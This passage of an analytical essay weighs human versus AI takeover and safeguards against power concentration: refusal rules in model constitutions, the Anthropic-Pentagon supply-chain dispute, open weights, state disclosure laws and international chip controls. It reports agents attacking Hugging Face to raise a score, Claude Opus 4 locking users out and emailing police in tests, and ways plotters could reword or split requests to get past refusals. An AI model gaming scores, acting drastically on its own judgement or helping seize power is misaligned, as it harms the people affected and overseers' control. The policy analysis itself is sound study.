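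A ruler's aims may also be too vague to settle new questions. If he wants his nation to rule forever, his AI might later have to decide whether citizens who move to another planet still belong to the nation, or whether a conscious computer program could. If he never had an opinion on this, the AI could estimate what he would have said, but several answers might fit everything he ever said or did. Caplan observes that a rule against all change is easier to follow than a rule against dangerous change, so a regime that wanted to avoid such questions might try to prevent anything new from happening. The resulting stagnation would be safe for the regime only if it had no rivals.

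Caplan also doubted that AI would remove those rivals. In reply to Bostrom, he argued that modern communications would spread a breakthrough to other countries before the first to make it could dominate the world. That was a reasonable view in 2008, and rivals still copy new models quickly. But if automated research made a lead of a few months decisive, the leader would need to keep its secrets only that long.

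Of these assumptions, the absence of rivals seems the hardest for a ruler to arrange. He could pay engineers to work on alignment and write longer instructions, but other nuclear powers would have strong reasons to stop him from dominating them. Lock-in within one country would be much less secure while those powers remained outside it.

### What people could lose

The worst danger is mass killing. Caplan estimates that totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, including about 65 million in Maoist China. Of the deaths in China, 30 million came from the famine caused by the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to transform the economy. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people in under four years. 80,000 Hours argues that democracy usually prevents such atrocities because much of the population has to support the government's general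 direction. A group that did not need that support could do things that almost everyone else found appalling.

People would lose their political standing even under a kind ruler. They could ask for better treatment but not insist on it. Some philosophers consider this an injustice in itself, however well people live, while those who care only about welfare would object mainly because the ruler might stop being kind.

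A small group would also bring fewer values and ways of life to decisions about the future, and its moral mistakes might never be corrected. In 1750, slavery was legal in most of the world, and a world ruler with the ordinary opinions of the time would probably have kept it. The small minority who opposed it then could publish and campaign, and they did not have to persuade everyone at once. Pennsylvania began gradual abolition in 1780, more than half a century before Britain ended slavery in most of its colonies. Someone who locked in today's values could make permanent a wrong that few people yet recognise.

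A ruler who cared about ethics could reflect on his views with excellent AI advice, and might make faster moral progress than a divided democracy. But nobody could force him to reflect or to act on a conclusion he disliked.

### The case for concentrated power

Some dangers of advanced AI come from having too many competitors. 80,000 Hours describes several ways concentrating power could help, but it is not convinced by the argument that rule by a few would turn out well.

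A sole developer would not have to neglect safety to stay ahead of a rival, so it could delay a model for a year if tests gave worrying results. This is a strong argument for a single AI project, and it partly explains why people propose one. But the prospect of permanent power could make developers and governments race harder until one of them won. Regulation or an agreement between countries might slow everyone down without giving one group control.

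One dominant power would remove the risk of war between great powers. Its rise would be dangerous, though, because a nuclear-armed country that expected to lose its independence might attack while it still could. Large wars can also happen inside a single state, as in nineteenth-century China, where the Taiping Rebellion killed at least 20 million people.

If only one group had access to the most capable AI, fewer people could use it to make biological weapons. This benefit may be the hardest to get any other way, since one reckless person with an unrestricted model could cause a disaster. Developers could still limit dangerous requests, and governments could invest in vaccines and other defences while leaving most uses of AI widely available. The group in control would also have the weapons itself, and nobody could deter it from using them.

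Material abundance could let a ruler be generous while giving up little. If the world economy grew 100-fold and he gave away 10% of its output, the population could live on ten times today's average income. He might well do so out of mild goodwill. But a world with divided power could have the same technology, and its people would have some means of defending their share.

A secure ruler whose main concern was survival would plausibly also have less reason to jail critics or torture opponents, because they could not threaten him. But Caplan argues that totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power and used the rest to change how people lived. A secure fanatic would still want to do that. Drugs or genetic engineering could eventually make people docile enough that he did not need violence, so fewer people would be killed, but they would still not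 be free.

The person who took power might be unusually capable and well-meaning, and might have done so reluctantly to stop a reckless race. 80,000 Hours thinks this is possible but unlikely, since people willing to seize power often have other bad traits. A well-intentioned ruler could also abandon those intentions once keeping promises became inconvenient.

Whether concentrating power is worth the risk depends partly on how bad human tyranny would be compared with the disasters concentration might prevent. Suppose a monopoly cut the chance of an AI takeover from 30% to 20% but raised the chance of human tyranny from 5% to 25%. The first risk would fall by 10 percentage points and the second would rise by 20, so the monopoly would be worthwhile only if human tyranny were less than half as bad as rule by misaligned AI.

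### Rule by a few people or by misaligned AI

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note, leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human takeover. He argues that evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in people, while developers reward AI for being helpful and honest and can monitor it far more closely than society monitors any person.

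The harm would depend less on the average person or AI than on the kind that would seize power. A person who seized power would be more likely than most to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous, and might enjoy cruelty or want revenge. An AI with strange aims would have no obvious reason to torture anyone, but an AI takeover would also suggest that training had gone badly wrong. Davidson thinks the main failure would be in getting the AI to accept human control, and that developers might still have given it fairly good values.

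He gives considerable weight to competence, because a human ruler might make enormous mistakes that a superintelligent AI would avoid. But the ruler could ask his own AI for advice. The ruler might also behave better once he was secure, if he had been ruthless mainly to win.

Davidson's greatest doubt about his conclusion is how developers will train future AI. If training mostly rewards AI for finishing tasks in automated environments, the AI may care more about efficiency and progress than about people, and could fill the future with activity that has little value to anyone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to get a better score are evidence for this worry.

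Others expect AI takeover to be worse. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalls that the question often came up at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent extreme suffering. The commenter says several people who considered it thought human takeover would probably be better on average. If misaligned AI would probably kill everyone, as Bensinger and colleagues expect, most people alive today would have a better chance of surviving under a dictator, who would likely want some other people around. But someone who feared endless deliberate cruelty more than extinction could still prefer AI takeover.

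## What could keep power divided

Either kind of takeover would be easier to prevent than to reverse. Researchers, companies and legislators have proposed many safeguards, and some are already partly in place. Nearly all of them restrain one group by giving another more power to stop it.

| Safeguard | Whom it restrains | Whom it strengthens | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that refuses to help seize power | People who use the AI | The developer that trains it, or the AI itself | The developer, or anyone who can retrain the model |
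| Limits in a supplier's contract | The customer, including an army | The supplier | A customer that can buy elsewhere |
| AI for courts, legislatures and auditors | The executive and the developers | The other branches of government | Whoever controls their budget or their service |
| Open-weight models | Leading developers and governments | Everyone else, including criminals | Nobody, once people have copies |
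| Disclosure and audit laws | Developers | Regulators and employees | Legislators |
| One national or international project | Competing companies or countries | The people who run the project | The governments that take part |
| A ban on superintelligence | All developers | The governments that enforce it | Any major power that withdraws |

A leader on the way to power could remove some of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues accept this, but they think safeguards could still greatly reduce the risk. No single person can abolish government oversight, for example. Some leaders might also consider seizing power only if it were easy, and safeguards could keep them from trying.

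### AI that refuses to help

Developers train their models to follow written rules, which can include a rule against helping anyone seize power. Anthropic included one in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The company asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that tyrants have always needed, and to refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

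Claude also has to distinguish a power grab from ordinary ambition, since people seek power legitimately when they run for office or start a company. The constitution suggests asking whether the person is using fair methods and acting openly, and whether courts, voters or the press could still hold them to account. Claude could help a candidate write a speech, but it should not help a president postpone an election in defiance of the courts. Claude must never help with the most extreme attempts to take control of a society, and it has to use its judgement about smaller ones.

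OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, gives the most authority to OpenAI's own rules, then to instructions from companies that build products on its models, then to those from individual users. OpenAI says nobody may use its models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic life. A ministry that bought access through an app could not cancel these rules, but OpenAI could.

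Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* reports that the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. These rules would have helped against the agents that attacked Hugging Face. They would do less against a plotter who already had authority over the model, because they would require the model to accept the plotter's control.

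In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three other legal scholars propose that developers train AI agents to refuse illegal orders, especially agents that work for governments. They worry about "AI henchmen", systems that are loyal to their users and willing to break the law for them. Unlike a human official, an AI doesn't risk prison when it carries out an illegal order. Under their proposal, elected legislators, rather than a company, would decide most of what the AI refuses. But a leader with a legislative majority can change the law. For example, a law-following AI might have helped Hugo Chávez's allies draft the statute that enlarged Venezuela's supreme court.

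Few published studies directly test whether a model would help with a coup, and the closest evidence concerns smaller wrongs. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), by Nils Köbis, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues, tested how people and language models reported die rolls for someone who would earn more from higher numbers. When told to cheat as much as possible, most people refused, while the models usually complied. Forbidding the specific form of cheating reduced it more than a general reminder to be ethical. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and little was at stake, but the result shows that a model can break a rule its developer thought it had learned. In July 2026, very few of OpenAI's agents declined to join the attack on Hugging Face.

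Plotters can also try again. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 90% of the time, and the user can reword it 20 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the model complies at least once is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

or 88%. A colonel who refused to join a coup might warn someone after the first approach. A model cannot do this unless its developer monitors the conversations, and a developer that monitored an army's conversations would learn a great many military secrets. A plotter could also split the plan into harmless-looking tasks, such as a list of barracks, a traffic study and a draft speech.

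A model's refusals restrain customers much more than the developer, which can train a new model that doesn't refuse. Davidson and colleagues therefore want AI systems that do AI research to refuse to insert secret loyalties into other models or get around security. They also want a developer's security to constrain even its senior executives, so that no chief executive could privately obtain a version that refuses nothing.

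### Does refusal give power to the AI?

Someone has to decide which orders are illegitimate. If Anthropic writes the rule, a private company decides when a government has gone too far. If Claude applies the rule by its own judgement, some of that power passes to the AI.

An AI that acted on its own judgement could do more than refuse to help. In May 2025, Anthropic reported tests in which Claude Opus 4 found evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. When it had suitable tools and instructions to take initiative, it often locked the users out of their systems or emailed journalists and the police. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the model may decline to take part, but it should not deceive people, sabotage their work or resist retraining. This limits the damage from a mistaken refusal, but it also means Anthropic can train Claude to stop refusing.

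In late 2026, companies began to argue openly about how much AI should decide. Critics use the term "handoverism" for the plan to eventually let AI take charge. Axios reported that executives at rival companies were attacking a supposedly common view inside Anthropic, that people should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. Dario Amodei called the description absurd. In a reply quoted in full by thezvi, he compared rule by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have claimed since ancient times that it produces faster and better decisions. Even if they were right, he wrote, nobody should give up self-government for efficiency. He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it drive a car or design a drug.

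Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also strongly disagree with gradually handing control to AI, and that Altman thinks companies must guard against both accidental and deliberate transfers. On November 30 they went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they want these limits because even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. They would relax the limits as safety measures improved and human abilities grew.

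These statements may matter less than what competition rewards. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" observed that organisations tend to give AI more of their work whatever their original goals, and that those that bet on AI have done best. Boaz Barak, also of OpenAI, wants people to stay in control by using trusted AI to monitor other AI, but concedes that the current path leads to a rapid loss of control. He would cap the rate of progress but does not know a good way to do it. Thezvi reviews the alternatives and concludes that the companies have no real plan, and that the only stable way to avoid handing control to AI is not to build superintelligence.

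An AI that can only refuse has much less power than one that governs, but its refusals matter more as it does more of the work. If one model drafted every order in a ministry, it could in effect veto any of the minister's orders that it judged illegitimate.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best-documented case of a developer refusing a government is Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts both sides accept. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance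 of Americans.

Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI could do. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told him that these concerns were "understandable", but that the department had many other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power over" it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree to serve without restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth issued the designation on March 3.

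A democratic argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters choose the president but not Anthropic's leaders. In Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute also argues that an army faces too much uncertainty when the supplier of an essential system reserves control over lawful military uses. Pentagon officials said they doubted whether Anthropic would keep its software working after one of its executives questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that the officials had misunderstood the exchange.

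The California court ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticizing it publicly and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation did not fit the law the government had used, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. Hegseth had weakened the government's case by threatening to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before calling it a danger, and his department weakened it further by continuing to negotiate with the company afterwards.

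The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on September 25 under a different law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after delivery. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

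The two courts could disagree about the designation because they applied different laws, but they also read the same events differently. The appeals court found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" in this law means something deceptive and subversive, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

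On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argues that the ruling turns a law about hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor. The government opposed the request on November 18, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

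Nobody in the dispute denies that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but the judges disagreed about whether it may also punish one for refusing. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that, on the appeals court's reading, the government could use this power against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs. Those could include restrictions trained into a model, since the court counted such training as manipulation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some tasks, so a developer that taught a military model to refuse to help with a coup might face the same charge.

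An AI that follows the law could avoid part of this conflict, since the Pentagon asked only for lawful uses and a coup is unlawful. But in a crisis, the president's lawyers would say his orders were lawful, and the supplier would have to accept their word or let its model judge whether the orders were lawful.

Anthropic's two contractual restrictions were also weak in practice, because the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. A contract restrains a customer only if someone would notice a breach. The company's strongest protection came from outsiders. Former judges, retired officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google all filed briefs supporting it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

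### Several suppliers and shared access

Hegseth's remark about other suppliers points to a problem with a common safeguard, buying military AI from several companies. Davidson and colleagues want governments to do this so that one hidden loyalty cannot affect the whole army. If each company has a 5% chance of selling a system with a hidden loyalty, a government with one supplier has a 5% chance of depending entirely on such systems. With five independent suppliers, that chance falls to less than one in a million, but the chance that at least one system has a hidden loyalty rises to 23%.

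But a government with many suppliers can also ignore an objection more easily. If each company has a 70% chance of refusing an improper demand, a single supplier blocks it 70% of the time. The chance that all five refuse is only

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

or 17%. Buying from several companies therefore protects a state from its suppliers but gives the public less protection from the state. A law or an industry standard that bound every supplier to the same limits would reduce this problem, though it would also give whoever wrote the standard more power.

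Limiting who can command military AI could help where procurement rules do not. Davidson and colleagues propose that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. For instance, an army could require separate commanders to authorise the machines around the capital, although this would slow its response to a real attack.

Courts and legislatures also need capable AI of their own to keep up with an automated executive. A court with an equally good model could search all the executive's decisions for signs of abuse and choose the few that deserve a hearing. Auditors with similar models could test a developer's claims.

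Some of this access exists, but the executive can influence it. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to offer Claude to all three branches of government through the General Services Administration, an executive agency that handles federal purchasing. Six months later the president ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. A legislature that bought its AI through such an agency could lose it because of a dispute it had no part in. It would be safer with its own contract, budget and technical staff.

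Countries can reduce their dependence on foreign developers by building their own data centres. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Five of them would hold about half a million chips, only about 3% of the world's total at the start of 2026 if each chip counts as one H100. They would also rely on imported chips, and the United States decides which countries can buy the most advanced American chips. More data centres abroad would give American companies less power over other countries, but would do little to stop the US government from restricting the supply of chips.

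### Open-weight models

Open-weight models spread capability furthest because no developer can withdraw them. On July 27, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Some American officials wanted to restrict access to Chinese models, while a coalition of companies asked policymakers not to restrict open weights. News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026) reports that 32 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, had signed the coalition's letter within days. Google joined later. Anthropic was the only major frontier developer not to support it, having long argued that more capable models need stronger safeguards.

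Altman argued in August that fear of losing control of AI could itself concentrate power by leading people to trade away too much liberty to feel safe, according to *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands* (Wheatley, 2026). OpenAI, which he runs, has a commercial interest in this argument. It released two smaller open-weight models in 2025 but keeps its best models closed.

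A model that is free to download can still be expensive to run. If each of Kimi K3's parameters takes up half a byte, the model needs 1,400 gigabytes of memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so running the model would take at least 18 chips, costing $450,000 at $25,000 each. A university or a newspaper group could afford that, but most people would have to rent access from a company with a data centre. Open weights therefore help middle-sized institutions more than individuals, and the owner of a million chips can still run far more copies than any of them.

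The main objection to open access is that some users will want to harm people, and can remove a model's safeguards by retraining it. Suppose 10 million people have access to a model that could help make a biological weapon, one in a million of them would try, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success in a year. The chance that at least one of the ten attempts succeeded would be nearly 10%. If a developer allowed only 10,000 people to use the model, with the same share of attackers, the chance would be about 0.01%. Better vaccines and screening of DNA orders could reduce the 10% risk without giving anyone control over access. If they cut each attempt's chance of success tenfold, the risk from open access would be about 1%.

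Dean Ball looks for a position between these extremes. He writes that the American founders wanted powerful people and institutions to check one another, and did not try to break power into the smallest possible pieces. He wants the law to favour individuals and small organisations wherever it can, and to restrict only a few very dangerous uses. People could use AI anonymously in many settings, but if an AI's action might injure bystanders, investigators should be able to trace it to a responsible person. Developers do not yet have a reliable way to provide both anonymity and traceability.

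### Disclosure, whistleblowers and audits

Other institutions can restrain a developer only if they know what it has built. Three American states have passed laws on this.

| Law | In force | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, reports of serious incidents within 15 days, whistleblower protection |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
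| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

New York's rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, about what one of OpenAI's heaviest internal users spends on AI in two months. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

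California's law also covers models that a developer uses only internally. Large developers must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. But the law defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from an incident involving dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or AI that escapes control. A chief executive who quietly used an unreleased model to gain influence over a government might never cause such an incident. The same definition limits the law's whistleblower protection, which mainly covers staff who work on catastrophic risks.

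Employees are often the first to know about a problem. According to a New York Times report that Görgen cites, OpenAI staff warned managers months before the Hugging Face attack that no one was adequately monitoring new models during tests. Managers replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. Whistleblower laws would let such employees safely report problems outside the company. This protection will lose much of its value as AI replaces the staff, so Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, wants companies to report to the government how much of their own research they have automated.

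Federal oversight is weaker. The White House commitment of September 29 encourages each company to hire an outside auditor, who would report to an independent committee. Mark Zuckerberg said this committee is the company's own board of directors, so a chief executive who controls the board, as he does, would receive the audit of his own company. The Speaker of the House promised consequences for companies that broke the agreement but did not specify them. Since then, a White House task force has adopted a charter for reporting break-ins and rogue models, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*.

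OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, modelled on the private regulator that supervises American stockbrokers. They expect to launch it by early 2027. Meta and Nvidia oppose it because they think it would protect the three largest developers from smaller competitors. Even if the founders mean well, a body that decides who may release a model could become a cartel, which antitrust law exists partly to prevent. Amodei says developers need an antitrust exemption before they can slow down together, while Altman thinks they can begin without one, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports a slowdown only if it is not controlled by a handful of organisations.

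### One project or an international authority

Some proposals would end the race by putting the most capable AI under one organisation. A government could merge its country's developers into a single national project, which would be easier to guard against foreign spies. No country had done this by December 2026. The project would take power from company executives, but nearly all of it would go to the head of government. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise against centralising unless other risks require it, and want any central project to have protections against coups from the start. These could include giving the legislature its own auditors inside the project, and requiring officials from different branches of government to approve any change to a model's loyalties.

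Altman discussed broader versions of this idea with OpenAI's staff in October, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026) gives more detail. In the first endgame, which Altman reportedly prefers, an international body would inspect the most powerful systems before release and control the world's use of compute. In the second, named after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the leading developers would merge into one laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. In the third, one developer would build AI that improves itself, pull ahead and cut its rivals off from chips. Altman called that outcome "terrible". He also said OpenAI would choose within a year which path to support.

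The model for the first endgame is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency can report a violation but cannot force a country to stop. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb four years later. An AI authority that could overrule the United States and China would need far more power, and whoever captured it would have no rivals. Bryan Caplan's warning about world government applies here, since such a regime would be the hardest to remove.

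A joint laboratory would end the race between its members, but they could no longer check one another's work from outside. Its directors would have exclusive access to the world's best AI, which they might be able to use to take over a country. CERN has never faced this problem because a particle accelerator can't be used that way.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises a plan for sharing control without a single authority, from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. The United States and China would agree to trace existing AI chips, control the supply of new ones, and move them all to data centres that both countries could inspect, so neither would have to trust the other. China might accept because it shares some American fears and is currently behind, so it would benefit from an enforced agreement that kept the two countries level.

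The forecasters think inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, since most are in enormous data centres. The world had about 20 million AI chips in August, so inspectors would miss 300,000, roughly a quarter as many as OpenAI had in late 2025. The forecasters calculate that a country with that many hidden chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The agreement would therefore have to achieve its purpose within ten or twenty years, and it might collapse sooner, as the nuclear agreement with Iran did after barely two years.

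Plan A restrains both governments abroad but could strengthen each at home. Once officials in Washington and Beijing knew where nearly every chip was and who could use it, they could deny compute to a newspaper, an opposition party or a smaller country. Foreign inspectors would check for secret military projects and have little reason to care about domestic repression.

A ban on superintelligence would avoid having to decide who should control it. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes banning both superintelligence and AGI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Governments would cap the compute that anyone could use to train or run a model, partly through security features in the chips, and hold developers strictly liable for harm from the most dangerous systems. Developers could still build capable tools with fewer of these abilities. In September 2026, Senator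 Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). It has not become law.

Even under a ban, a would-be dictator would have weaker AI, which could be enough for mass surveillance or a partly automated police force. Enforcing the ban would also require access to every large data centre. If a government stopped everyone else while its own army kept a secret project, it would gain the exclusive access that the ban was supposed to prevent. Inspectors from rival countries would be the best protection against that, but getting the United States and China to let them in would be a problem.
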